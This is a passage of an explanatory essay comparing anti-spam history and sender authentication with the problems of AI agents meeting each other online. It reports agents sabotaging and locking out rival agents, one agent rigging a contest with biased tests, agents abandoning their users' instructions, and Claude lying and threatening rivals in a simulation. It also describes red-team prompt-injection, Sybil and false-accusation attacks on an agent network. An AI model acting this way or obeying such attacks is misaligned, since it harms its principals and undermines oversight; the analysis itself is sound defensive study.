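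PharmaMaster may have gone to such trouble over $4 a mailing out of worry about how large the register could become. Swire hoped that big internet providers would adopt the method, and they could have registered all their customers, including the few who buy from spam. A spammer who expected that had good reason to destroy Blue Security while it was small. Most of what we know about PharmaMaster's motives comes from Reshef, however, and eWeek's *The secret anti-spammer death squads* describes some of that account as self-congratulatory.

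### The attack on Spamhaus

A defender can provoke an attack without striking back. Spamhaus, a non-profit whose blocklists many mail servers consult, only advises others on which traffic to refuse. In March 2013, after it listed the Dutch hosting company CyberBunker, someone flooded Spamhaus's website with traffic. In *The DDoS that almost broke the Internet*, Prince (2013) reports that the flood was about 10 gigabits per second when Spamhaus asked his company, Cloudflare, for help on March 18, and that it grew to 85 and eventually to about 300.

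Sven Olaf Kamphuis, who claimed to speak for CyberBunker, said the hosting company was behind the attack. Scientific American's *The Truth behind the "Biggest Cyber Attack in History"* quotes his complaint that "nobody ever deputized Spamhaus" to decide what belongs on the internet. Congestion affected some other internet users too, but InternetNews' *Spamhaus DDoS Attack Doesn't Take Site, CloudFlare CDN or the Internet Down* reports that it was almost entirely limited to Europe and, briefly, Asia.

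Spamhaus survived the attack because Cloudflare could absorb the traffic by spreading it over many data centres, whereas Blue Security had redirected the attack traffic to a blog host that was not prepared for it. Spamhaus was also not counterattacking, so the attackers could only try to make it stop publishing its opinion.

Much of the flood came from machines that were not involved in the dispute. The attackers sent short queries to misconfigured Domain Name System servers and forged the victim's address as the sender. The servers sent their much longer answers to the victim.

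### Automatic replies and loops

Challenge-response systems, which some people used against spam, had the same flaw of replying to forged addresses. Such a system holds a message from an unknown sender and replies with a challenge, such as a link to click or a distorted word to type. If the sender responds correctly, the system delivers the message and saves the address. Most spammers never read replies, so this stops nearly all their mail. But they forge the sender's address, so the challenge goes to whoever owns that address.

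If a spammer forges Alice's address as the sender of a million messages and 1% of the recipients use challenge-response, Alice gets 10,000 challenges about an email she never sent. If she mistakenly answers one, she lets the spam through to that recipient.

Two of these systems can also block each other. Alice writes to Bob, and his system sends her a challenge. Her system doesn't recognise the sender, so it holds the challenge and replies with its own. At best, both messages wait forever, and at worst, the two systems keep sending each other challenges.

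If every automatic message triggers *g* more on average, and *g* is less than 1, then one message leads to a total of

1 + *g* + *g*² + … = 1/(1 − *g*).

This is 2 messages when *g* is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.9, but when *g* reaches 1 the exchange never ends. Developers of email software reduced *g* by labelling automatic messages so that other programs would not answer them, and by limiting how often a program could reply to the same address. These measures stopped the loops but not the challenges to people like Alice, because the system still couldn't tell that her address was forged.

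AI agents can make the same mistake. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave agents their own email accounts and told them to reply when appropriate. One agent kept answering emails it had already answered because nobody had specified when to stop. The researchers eventually restricted it to unread mail. That works for a single agent, but two agents could still reply to each other endlessly because each new reply arrives unread. Limiting the number of replies an agent can send to the same correspondent would stop the loop.

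### Three agents with incompatible tasks

In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic tested what happens when agents have instructions that can't all be carried out, after seeing similar behaviour in real use. Each run used three copies of the same Claude model on separate virtual machines. The researchers told each copy to convert the same Python program into a different programming language. The program was on a fourth machine that all three could reach, and none of the agents knew about the others at first. They all had administrator privileges on the shared machine, so any of them could lock the others out. The researchers watched each group for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times per model.

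Every model soon treated the other agents as saboteurs and began to sabotage them. Agents shut down each other's programs, disabled each other's accounts and disguised their own software as another agent's. Some of the software they used for this could copy itself.

The researchers sorted the runs by outcome. A run ended by force if an agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. The rest never settled. Mythos 5 reached a truce in about 118 of its 120 runs (98%). Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

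The 98% figure includes some runs in which a Mythos 5 agent first locked the others out, then restored their access and negotiated. Mythos Preview did this too. A real company could lose work during the lockout, and a more capable agent can do such damage faster.

In many of the successful runs, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions. They left apologies and explanations in shared files, removed their sabotage and asked for a human to intervene. Some Mythos 5 groups held a contest to see which programming language's version performed best. In one of these, the agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and it won. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions, which ended the fight, but no one had asked those users whether they agreed to the contest.

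The researchers assigned the conflict and granted the privileges, so the experiment doesn't show how often agents will get into such fights. With narrower permissions, no agent could have locked out the others. Shapira and colleagues saw another agent with too much power. Someone other than its owner asked it to delete an email containing a secret. It had no tool for deleting individual emails, so, with that person's approval, it reset its email client and lost access to its mail.

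All three agents in Anthropic's runs were also copies of one model, so when one proposed a truce, the others were likely to accept. Agents from different companies may find a truce harder to reach, because every agent has to agree. If each of *n* agents independently agrees with probability *q*, the chance of a truce is *qⁿ*. When *q* is 90%, that chance is 73% with three agents, 35% with ten and about 0.5% with fifty.

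### Amazon against Perplexity and Meta

Companies also obstruct each other's agents. The best-documented case involves Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon requires shopping agents to identify themselves and wants the right to refuse them. Comet sent Amazon's website the same identifying text that Google's Chrome browser sends, so its visits looked like an ordinary customer's.

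Amazon blocked Perplexity's AI agent, Comet, on August 19, 2025. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version that got around the block, according to *Demand to Cease and Desist* by Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025). Amazon's engineers had spent far longer learning to distinguish Comet from ordinary customers. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that Amazon put its losses at well over $260,000.

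Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its agent off Amazon's site, but an appeals court paused the order that month (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026) and threw it out on August 4. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains the reasoning. The law punishes a person who accesses a computer without authorisation. Comet runs on the user's computer, which contacts Amazon directly, while Perplexity's servers only send Comet instructions. The court therefore decided that the user accessed Amazon's site, using the assistant as a tool.

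In the latest ruling, on September 10, the appeals court rejected Amazon's request to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). But the August decision depends on how Comet works, and it leaves Amazon free to enforce its terms of service as a contract. Amazon tried to do so in an amended complaint on September 21, where it also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

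A day earlier, Amazon had started to block Meta's agent, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon objected that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' passwords. Meta had said Muse can use a password without seeing it. Muse runs on Meta's machines, not the user's, so the reasoning that protected Comet may not apply to it. According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents too.

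Like a spammer, Comet hid its identity and evaded a block. But a spammer is a stranger to the recipient, while Comet acts for someone who has an Amazon account and wants to buy something. Amazon argues that such agents endanger customers' data and may miss the best price or delivery option. Perplexity replies that Amazon wants to protect its advertising business, which brought in $17.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Both could be right, since security researchers had found ways to steal data through Comet, and Amazon can't charge advertisers for ads shown only to an agent. A mailbox provider and its users both want less spam, but a shop may profit from blocking an agent that helps its customers.

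### Crawlers and decoy pages

Many website owners also want to keep out AI companies' crawlers, the programs that copy web pages in bulk. The traditional method is a public file called robots.txt, which asks the crawlers it lists to stay away. PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* reports that Amazon used it in August 2025 to exclude bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Crawlers can ignore the file, so some sites make each visitor's browser solve a computational puzzle, and others serve decoy pages.

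In March 2025, Cloudflare introduced AI Labyrinth, which adds links that human visitors can't see. A crawler that follows them gets a series of AI-generated pages on irrelevant subjects. This wastes the operator's computing power and identifies the crawler as a bot, since a person is very unlikely to click through several of these pages. Plice, Melville and Pavlov wanted to use fake customers against spammers in a similar way.

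Decoy pages are less likely than challenge emails to affect bystanders. A website sends the page back over the connection that the crawler opened, so a forged return address can't direct it to someone else. But decoy pages can catch honest agents. A shopping agent that reads a page's code may follow a link hidden from its user and waste the user's tokens on nonsense. Crawlers can also learn to skip hidden links, and then the site has to disguise them better.

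### What makes blocking escalate

The agents in Anthropic's experiment fought partly because they misread the situation. An agent whose work keeps disappearing can't easily tell whether the cause is an attacker or a colleague with other instructions. An agent could prevent much of this confusion by leaving a note about what it is doing and for whom before it changes anything on a shared machine. Explanations help less when interests conflict. Amazon had been telling Perplexity what it wanted since November 2024, and PharmaMaster understood what Blue Security was trying to do.

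Speed makes any such conflict worse. Perplexity needed a day to get around Amazon's block, and PharmaMaster needed half an hour to find his next target. Agents can go through many rounds of sabotage before a person notices. It would help to treat blocking and retaliation differently, because a defender under attack has to block at once but can usually wait for a person's approval before it disables someone else's account or floods their website. Blue Security's users would have lost little by waiting a day to send their opt-out requests.

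The people involved also disagreed about who had the right to decide. Reshef said he had no authority to start a war, and Kamphuis said that nobody had given Spamhaus the authority to judge CyberBunker. The fight between Anthropic's agents was easier to settle, because the owner of the shared machine could have ended it by choosing a language. Amazon and Perplexity have a court to settle their dispute, but nine months passed between the lawsuit and the appeal ruling, while Perplexity had changed its software in a day.

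### Why some agents made peace and spammers didn't

Spammers had nothing to offer filter developers, and newcomers could have undone any agreement. Blue Security came closest to a truce because it asked for little. It still needed every large spammer to accept, or at least not to fight back, but one refused.

The agents in Anthropic's experiment had more to gain from a fair contest than from a fight. Suppose that finishing the task is worth *V* to each agent, the three are equally strong, and a fight reduces each agent's payoff by *k*. On average, an agent gets *V*/3 − *k* from fighting and *V*/3 from a fair contest, so the contest is better whenever *k* is greater than zero. The agents could also check that the others kept their promises, because they could all inspect the shared machine. Any loss from giving way fell on their principals, which may have made the agents too willing to give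 way.

An agent that makes peace easily is also easier to exploit, since an opponent can agree to stop and then carry on. Training agents to resist exploitation can also have bad effects. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes how Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated vending-machine business. Anthropic attributed this to business training and to training against hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when the company left both out of Opus 4.8's training.

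Disputes between companies such as Amazon and Perplexity should be easier to settle than disputes with spammers, because the companies know who they are dealing with and there is money to share. Perplexity could identify its agent and pay a commission in return for access. Amazon's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company was talking to possible partners with shopping agents, and a consultant told PPC Land that almost all the merchants his firm spoke to were keen to work with agents. Many of these disputes will probably end in contracts. Someone who anonymously sends prompt injections has no reason to sign a contract, so defences against these attacks will have to work without the attacker's cooperation.

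## Sender identity and reputation

A mailbox provider can keep a record of a spammer's past mail without the spammer's cooperation. If it knows who sent a new message, it can use that sender's record to decide how far to trust the message. SMTP made this difficult because it let senders put any name they liked on a message. Engineers have since added checks that make a sender's name much harder to fake.

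### One message, four checks

Suppose Alice at a.example writes to Bob at b.example again. Her provider's server, which has the IP address 192.0.2.99, connects to the server at Bob's provider.

Bob's server can first check whether that address has sent spam before. In 1997, the engineers Dave Rand and Paul Vixie began sharing a list of addresses that had sent them spam, and others soon published similar blocklists. *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (Levine, 2010) explains how a server consults one through the Domain Name System (DNS). The server reverses the four numbers in the address and adds the name of the list, so for 192.0.2.99 it might look up 99.2.0.192.bad.example.com. If it finds an entry, the address is on the list, and the server can refuse the connection or raise the message's spam score. Most legitimate mail comes from addresses with no entry.

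A mail server's manager who uses a blocklist has to trust whoever runs it. Levine notes that some operators who wanted to close a blocklist changed it to include every address on the internet. Any server still using such a list would have refused all incoming mail.

Alice's server then gives a sender's address in an SMTP command called MAIL FROM. The Sender Policy Framework, or SPF, lets the owner of a domain publish a list of the machines that may use the domain in this command. To run the check described in *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email* (Kitterman, 2014), Bob's server looks up the list for a.example and sees whether it includes 192.0.2.99. The owner of a domain that never sends mail can publish an empty list. But SPF doesn't check the "From" line that Bob sees, which can contain a different address.

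Alice's server then sends the message itself, with a DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) signature. The server computes the signature from the text and some of the header lines, using a private key, and adds the name of the domain that signed. Bob's server gets the matching public key from the DNS and verifies the signature. The check fails if someone changed the signed text in transit. However, a spammer can sign a message with the key of a domain they own and still write Alice's address in the "From" line.

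The last check, DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance), passes a message only if SPF or DKIM succeeds for a domain that matches the one in the "From" line. Herr and Levine (2026), in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, call this match "alignment". Under the usual "relaxed" setting, mail.a.example matches a.example because they belong to the same organisation. The domain's owner publishes a preference for how to handle messages that fail: "none", "quarantine" (treat as suspicious) or "reject". Bob's provider may overrule this preference, for instance when it knows that a trusted forwarding service caused the failure.

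The following table shows the results for five messages that all appear to come from Alice or someone with a similar address:

| Message | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's own message | pass | pass | pass |
| Spammer forges a.example everywhere | fail | no valid signature | fail |
| Spammer authenticates their own domain but writes a.example in the "From" line | pass | pass | fail |
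| Spammer registers a1.example and uses it everywhere | pass | pass | pass |
| Alice's message, automatically forwarded without changes | usually fail | pass | pass |

The fourth message matters most because the spammer did everything correctly. Herr and Levine state that DMARC doesn't address lookalike domains or a false name displayed beside a genuine address. They also write that passing DMARC doesn't guarantee that delivering the message would be "safe or desirable".

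### Spammers authenticated first

When Microsoft released Sender ID, a relative of SPF, in 2004, more spammers than legitimate senders used it at first. Spammers passed its check by registering new domains and publishing the right records. Anyone who treated a pass as a sign of good mail would have let in more spam.

Authentication is useful because it lets a provider keep an accurate record for each name. Suppose a bank sends a million genuine messages and spammers send nine million that forge its address. Without authentication, the provider finds that 90% of the mail in the bank's name is spam, which doesn't help it identify the genuine messages. With authentication, it can separate the bank's million messages, see that almost nobody complains about them, and deliver the next one. The forgeries no longer affect the bank's reputation, and spammers can no longer use that reputation to get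 their mail delivered.

Providers already kept such records for IP addresses, but spammers changed addresses easily. Around 2007, one botnet operator rented out infected computers for $3 a month each. Most blocklists updated once an hour, so some spammers bought enough bandwidth to send tens of millions of messages from an address before its listing took effect. The next owner of the address could inherit its bad reputation. Kitterman expects domain reputations to be more accurate because domains tend to keep the same owner for longer.

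A domain can still cover many people. DMARC confirms that a message came from a.example but not that Alice wrote it, since only her provider knows which user sent it. A provider with a billion users therefore has to stop its customers from sending spam, or the spam will damage the domain's reputation for all of them.

Senders adopted these checks slowly when they had a choice. By 2007, almost 40% of legitimate email complied with Sender ID. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) found SPF records on 56.5% of 12 million domains. Adoption was much faster when it was required. In 2017 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to adopt SPF, DKIM and DMARC within a year. *The Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that DMARC use at those agencies rose from about 14% to over 91% in eighteen months, and later to over 99%.

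### Rules for bulk senders

In October 2023, *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) announced that bulk senders would have to authenticate their mail from February 2024. Yahoo backed the same requirements. Google had no legal authority over other people's mail, but few businesses are willing to lose contact with everyone who uses Gmail.

Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. Google counts mail from a domain and its subdomains together, and a sender who reaches the threshold once is permanently classed as a bulk sender. Bulk senders need SPF, DKIM and a DMARC record, and the domain in the "From" line has to match the domain used for SPF or DKIM. Their marketing messages need a one-click way to unsubscribe.

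Google also expects senders to keep their user-reported spam rate below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%, which is 15 reports per 5,000 messages. A sender above 0.3% can't get Google's help with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below that level for seven days in a row. This limit matters most for spam, because a spammer can set up DKIM in an afternoon but can't easily stop recipients from reporting the messages.

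Marcel Becker of Yahoo, quoted by Mailgun, said that spammers can't avoid the requirements by staying just under the published threshold: "If you send 4,999 messages, you still have to follow the requirements." Even if a spammer could safely send 4,999 messages a day from each domain, reputation would still make spam more expensive by forcing the spammer to keep buying new domains. If a domain cost $5 and lasted ten days before its reputation was ruined, the domains alone would cost about $100 per million messages, more than the entire $80 that spammers paid at retail when Kanich and colleagues studied Storm.

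Microsoft followed on April 2, 2025, when it announced rules for Outlook.com, Hotmail and Live addresses in *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* (Puneeth, 2025). Domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day must pass all three checks. Microsoft first planned to put failing messages in the junk folder, but at the end of April it decided to reject them from May 5, according to an update in its *email protection basics*. However, Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* still describes the junk folder as the first step and rejection as a later possibility.

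Google and Microsoft both enforce their rules in 2026. Google has been rejecting more non-compliant mail since November 2025. In March, a contractor for a public service that emails 20,000 to 25,000 notifications a day reported that Microsoft had rejected a large number of them (kho_dxc (2026), in *Failed to send emails to outlook/hotmail recipients, returns error 550 5.7.515*). The notifications had passed SPF and DMARC but failed DKIM. The rules also burden legitimate senders, especially small ones.

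The rules still have large gaps. Google's rules cover mail to personal accounts but not to the business accounts it hosts. Microsoft has also left out businesses for now, explaining in the comments on its announcement that they route mail in complicated ways that can break DMARC. Both companies accept a DMARC preference of "none", which lets a domain's owner comply without asking anyone to block forgeries. *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026) reports that the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, moved DMARC onto its formal standards track only on May 20, 2026.

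### What the rules achieved

Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages after the new rules, or 265 billion fewer in 2024, according to Google's figures in Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. An earlier, weaker requirement had already cut such messages by 75%, as Kumaran reported. These are large drops, but the figures count unauthenticated messages, not spam. If a shop adds DKIM to its newsletter, the number of unauthenticated messages falls, but its customers receive the same mail. Gmail blocks nearly 15 billion messages a day, according to Kumaran, so even if all 265 billion had been spam, they would equal only about 18 days of what it blocks.

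Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* gives a figure closer to what users experience. Users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. Google credits security features it launched over the year, but doesn't separate the effect of the sender rules from that of better filters. The rules probably helped, since they make it harder to impersonate a bank, but the figure doesn't show by how much.

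Gmail was already stopping more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware before the rules took effect. Authentication therefore made a working system more precise, and it kept forgers from damaging legitimate senders' reputations.

### Why caller authentication achieved less

Telephone callers could display any number, just as spammers could write any "From" line. Under a system called STIR/SHAKEN, the caller's telephone company signs the call and grades how much it knows about the call's origin. An "A" means the company knows who the customer is and that they have the right to use the number. A "B" means it knows only who the customer is, and a "C" means it knows only where the call entered its network. The recipient's telephone company verifies the signature. US regulators required large carriers to use the system on the internet-based parts of their networks from June 30, 2021.

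Robocalls, which play a recorded message or use automatic dialling, did not decline much. YouMail, which makes call-blocking software, estimated that Americans received 58.5 billion in 2019, 50.5 billion in 2021 and 52.8 billion in 2024. These totals include calls people want, such as appointment reminders. The Federal Trade Commission said in November 2024 that complaints about unwanted calls had fallen by more than half since 2021, so some of the worst calls may have become rarer. Some people may also have stopped answering or complaining.

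A DKIM signature travels inside the email, so even a server that doesn't support DKIM can pass it along. A phone call's signature, however, can be lost when the call crosses older equipment. If a call passes through three companies and each preserves the signature 80% of the time, the signature arrives only 51% of the time.

The larger problem is probably that telephone companies can do less than email providers after the check. A robocaller who rents a number legitimately can earn an "A", just as a spammer with a new domain can pass DMARC. But Gmail can then read the message, compare it with billions of others and count the complaints. A telephone company has no message to read before the phone rings, and it has to be careful about blocking because a wrongly blocked call could be an emergency. Robocallers can also spread their calls over many numbers, so that each has little history. Authentication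 helped email more because email already had strong filters and a large supply of complaints.

### The cost of a new name

If senders can freely replace a name that has a bad reputation, a reputation system can punish only those who choose to keep their names. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) used game theory to model players who meet at random, either cooperate or cheat, and can return under a new name. These players can still cooperate if they distrust newcomers who haven't yet "paid their dues". Friedman and Resnick showed that no other arrangement does substantially better as long as names are free.

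A simplified version shows how large the dues have to be. Suppose that cheating once earns *G*, a new name costs *F*, and a newcomer makes *d* less on each deal than a trusted trader does, for the first *n* deals. Cheating and starting again doesn't pay if

*F* + *nd* > *G*.

If cheating earns $50, a name costs $10 and a newcomer makes $2 less per deal, the period of distrust has to last more than 20 deals to make cheating unprofitable. An honest newcomer loses as much as a returning cheat, because nobody can tell them apart. This loss is the social cost in the title of Friedman and Resnick's paper, "The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms". They suggested an entry fee, or a system in which a trusted authority gives each person one name that they can't replace.

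For a fraud worth $2,000, the same newcomer would need almost 1,000 deals, which is unrealistic. Reducing *G* makes more sense. If a marketplace limits new agents to $20 deals, it needs to distrust them for only slightly longer than five deals at that level, and can then raise the limit gradually. Email providers similarly expect new senders to increase their volume slowly.

Names that are easy to create also let one person pretend to be many, which is called a Sybil attack. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur argued that such attacks are always possible without a central authority to vouch for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions. The danger is greatest when people treat agreement as evidence. Suppose each of three strangers has a 10% chance of telling you a particular lie. If they are independent, all three will tell it one time in 1,000, but if one person controls them all,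 they will tell it one time in ten. When one person controls every account, *ρ* is 1 in the formula for the effective number of independent agents, so any number of accounts counts as one.

### Names for agents

Several new identity schemes for agents closely resemble those for email. Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare promoted in 2025, works much like DKIM. An agent's operator publishes a public key on its domain, and the agent signs each web request with the matching private key. The website fetches the public key and verifies the signature, which expires quickly so that nobody who copies it can reuse it for long. OpenAI adopted signed requests for its ChatGPT agent in 2025, and Visa used the same method in its Trusted Agent Protocol that October.

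An operator can also sign an agent card, the public file that describes an agent in Google's Agent2Agent protocol, but the protocol doesn't require a signature. A signature shows only who published the card, so a fraudulent travel agency can validly sign one that falsely advertises cheap flights.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed records, called mandates, to show what a user has permitted an agent to buy. A user who is present signs the exact contents of a shopping cart, while one who wants the agent to buy something later signs conditions in advance, such as a maximum price. Mandates protect against an agent that exceeds its instructions and give both sides evidence in a dispute, but a thief can also sign a valid mandate for his own agent.

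*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes a more ambitious approach in which each running copy of an AI system has an identifier. Someone dealing with a copy could look up relevant information, such as its safety certifications, and an investigator could find out whom to contact after an incident. This would be more specific than email's system, which identifies only the domain. However, an operator could create a thousand identities in a minute by starting a thousand copies. A copy's identifier is useful for tracing what happened, but reputation has to attach to a party that is harder to duplicate.

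Many organisations have announced support for these schemes. Google named more than 60 partners when it launched the payments protocol. Actual use has been less consistent, at least in shopping, as Amazon's complaints about Muse and Comet show.

AI agents have a reason not to identify themselves that legitimate email senders never had. A shop that authenticates its newsletter is more likely to reach the inbox, and even spammers rushed to adopt Sender ID because they thought it would help them. But a shopping agent that identifies itself to Amazon becomes easier to block, so honest operators may choose not to identify their agents. Websites could change this by offering identified agents benefits such as faster access or fewer puzzles to solve.

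### An agent that wanted a label

*AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026) describes an email to the security expert Bruce Schneier from an AI agent calling itself Tenner. The agent explained that it had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. Its rules forbade forging documents or denying that it was an AI if someone sincerely asked. Tenner wrote that identity verification had blocked it "zero times in twenty hours", because other barriers always stopped it first. Several sites showed it captchas, the puzzles meant to keep out bots. GitHub refused its IP address, and a discussion site deleted its post because the account was less than a week old.

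Tenner also complained that sites treated it the same whether or not it declared itself an AI. It had set up a working email address without buying a domain, and six of the seven messages it sent got through. A market for AI agents accepted a cryptographic key Tenner had created thirty seconds earlier, but the only suitable job there required a stake of $13.27 for a chance at $10.50.

This anecdote is one agent's account of its own day, and a language model can get such details wrong. Still, the barriers it describes are familiar from email. A site that distrusts accounts less than a week old makes newcomers wait before it trusts them, and IP reputation serves the same purpose as a blocklist. These methods work without identifying anyone, so they can't distinguish an honest agent from a dishonest one.

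### A network of over 100 agents

*Red-teaming a network of agents* (Microsoft Research, April 2026) describes what happened when researchers attacked a network in which every agent already had a name and a reputation. More than 100 agents, each acting for a human principal, used an internal Microsoft platform where they could post in a forum, send private messages, trade goods and pay each other. They ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5, and a timer activated each one every few minutes. Agents voted on each other's posts, and those with low scores lost access to some tools. Agents also had to wait 30 minutes between posts.

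In the first attack, the researchers sent one agent a message disguised as a relay game, with instructions to look up its principal's private wallet data, send the data back, and forward the instructions to another agent of its choice. All six agents in the test group did so. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. The attack used over 100 language model calls, which the victims' principals would have had to pay for.

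Sender authentication would not have stopped this message, because after the first step each agent received it from a genuine colleague with a good record. Email worms spread the same way, by sending themselves from a victim's real account to the victim's contacts. A limit on how many times a message can pass from agent to agent would have helped more, and Microsoft Research recommends one.

The second attack used the reputation system directly. The attacker persuaded an agent called Bob to post a false warning that another agent, Charlie, was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few other agents to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and Bob wrote 108 of them. Some agents invented evidence, such as a claim that Charlie had been "probing for access permissions". One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt", and its comment got more downvotes than upvotes. Nothing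 in the thread connected it to the attacker.

Gmail's complaint system is less vulnerable to this because people report messages they received, whereas the agents could condemn Charlie without having dealt with Charlie. A marketplace could accept complaints only from agents that had completed a transaction with the accused, and count each principal once however many agents they run. An attacker could still ruin someone's reputation, but would have to make real purchases to do it, which costs more than posting a comment.

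For the third attack, the researchers registered three accounts with official-sounding names. Each account contacted the same victim about a made-up audit and named the other two as people who could confirm it. When the victim tried to verify the story, it reached the attacker again. One agent got all three messages within eight seconds, then disclosed the names of five agents it had exchanged private messages with and summaries of those conversations. Another ran a function that added the attacker's text to its own permanent instructions.

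Some agents refused, and one replied that "a chorus is not a credential", which summarises the Sybil problem well. The report says only that "many" agents complied, so we can't calculate a success rate. Those that complied looked for a second opinion, as a careful person might, but they let the stranger choose who would give it. An agent should instead contact the supposed auditor's organisation through an address it already has, as people should when someone claiming to be from their bank calls.

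The researchers also got private information without contacting the victim. They told Charlie to act as an "onboarding buddy" for Bob, and Charlie wrote its own friendly questions. Over five messages, Bob revealed its principal's medical schedule, preferred pharmacy, emergency contact and need for a disability accommodation, and Charlie passed these on. The questions did come from Charlie, so checking the sender's identity would have made them look safer than they were.

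Some agents also began to defend the network without specific instructions. One posted frequent warnings about suspicious content, although its instructions were only to protect its principal's data. Another wrote a privacy manifesto that became one of the most popular posts. Other agents later repeated the manifesto's language when they refused attacks that had worked before, and new agents picked up the same norms before anyone attacked them.

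This is encouraging, but Microsoft Research calls these "early signs", and no comparison shows how much the manifesto reduced the attacks' success. The false accusation spread through the same forum and votes. A network in which agents readily adopt each other's warnings will adopt some false ones, just as shared blocklists can spread one operator's mistake to thousands of mail servers. The agents were assistants to colleagues on a company platform, and agents may be more suspicious of strangers on the open internet. Newer models may also do better, but the researchers deliberately tested ordinary features, such as forwarding and asking for help, that a useful agent can't simply refuse to use.

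### What agent reputation would need

An agent's reputation would have to belong to someone who loses money if it is ruined. For Muse, that could be Meta. If websites judged all Muse agents by Meta's record, Meta would have a strong reason to stop the few users who abuse them, as large mailbox providers do with users who send spam. For an agent on somebody's laptop, the reputation would have to be tied to a domain or account that takes time or money to replace. Websites could still admit newcomers, but with small spending limits.

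A reputation system also needs reliable complaints. Gmail gets them from people who can see that a message is spam, but the participants in Anthropic's Project Deal couldn't tell that a weaker agent had got them a worse price. Agents' reputations will therefore work better for failures that leave clear evidence, such as goods that never arrive or a charge above the agreed price. Signed mandates could help by recording what both sides agreed to, but they won't show that a legal bargain was a poor one.

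Even if all complaints are honest, it takes many deals to measure a low rate of cheating. Suppose a marketplace wants to know whether an agent cheats in fewer than 0.3% of its deals, which matches the spam complaint rate at which Gmail penalises bulk senders. An agent that cheats exactly that often has a 0.997*ⁿ* chance of completing *n* deals without cheating anyone, and that chance stays above 5% until about 1,000 deals. A bulk emailer sends that many messages in a few minutes, but a personal shopping agent might take years to make that many deals. This is another reason to judge the company that runs the agents instead of each agent separately.

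Someone also has to combine different shops' records of an agent. Google sees a sender's mail to all Gmail users, but a shop sees only an agent's visits to that shop, so a dishonest agent could visit a thousand shops and look new at each one. Companies such as Cloudflare, which handle traffic for many websites, could connect these visits. So could payment networks, which already see purchases across many merchants. That would give these companies a lot of information about people's shopping and the power to exclude an agent from much of the web. Any such system would need an appeals process, because a false accusation could get an agent blocked at many sites.

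Past behaviour also predicts an agent's future behaviour less reliably than a newsletter's. An operator can replace the model overnight, and one message containing a prompt injection can turn an agent with a perfect record against its principal. A marketplace could temporarily lower an agent's spending limit after a major change of model, much as mailbox providers are wary of a domain that suddenly sends ten times its usual volume. Because a trusted agent may have been hijacked, an agent that receives a request for wallet data from one should ask its principal first, as it would if the request came from anyone else.

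## Making senders pay

Sender reputation makes spammers pay indirectly, because they have to keep replacing ruined names. Charging for each message would be more direct. Spam earns so little per message that even a small charge would end most of it. Bill Gates once suggested postage of a penny or less. At a penny each, the messages that mail servers accepted from Storm's pharmacy campaign would have cost $827,000, about 300 times the value of the sales they led to.

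Email systems could require senders to spend computing time, pay money, or risk a deposit. Engineers and economists worked out all three approaches in detail, but none became a general feature of email.

### Paying with computation

In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that a sender's computer should solve a puzzle for each message, an idea now known as proof of work. Dwork, Goldberg and Naor explain in *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam* that a stranger would have to attach proof of a computation done "just for me and just for this message". If the puzzle takes ten seconds, one computer can send at most 8,640 messages a day.

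The best-known version is Hashcash, which Adam Back invented independently in 1997. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a string of bits that looks random. The sender's computer combines the recipient's address, the time and a number, and tries different numbers until the hash of the combination begins with *k* zeros. This takes 2ᵏ tries on average, or about a million when *k* is 20, but the recipient can check the answer by computing one hash. A spammer can't reuse the answer for someone else, because the hash depends on the recipient's address.

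*"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (Laurie and Clayton, 2004) examines how hard the puzzles would have to be to reduce spam to 1% of the volume of legitimate mail. It exempts mailing lists, which can't solve a puzzle for every subscriber. That leaves an average of about 60 legitimate emails per computer per day.

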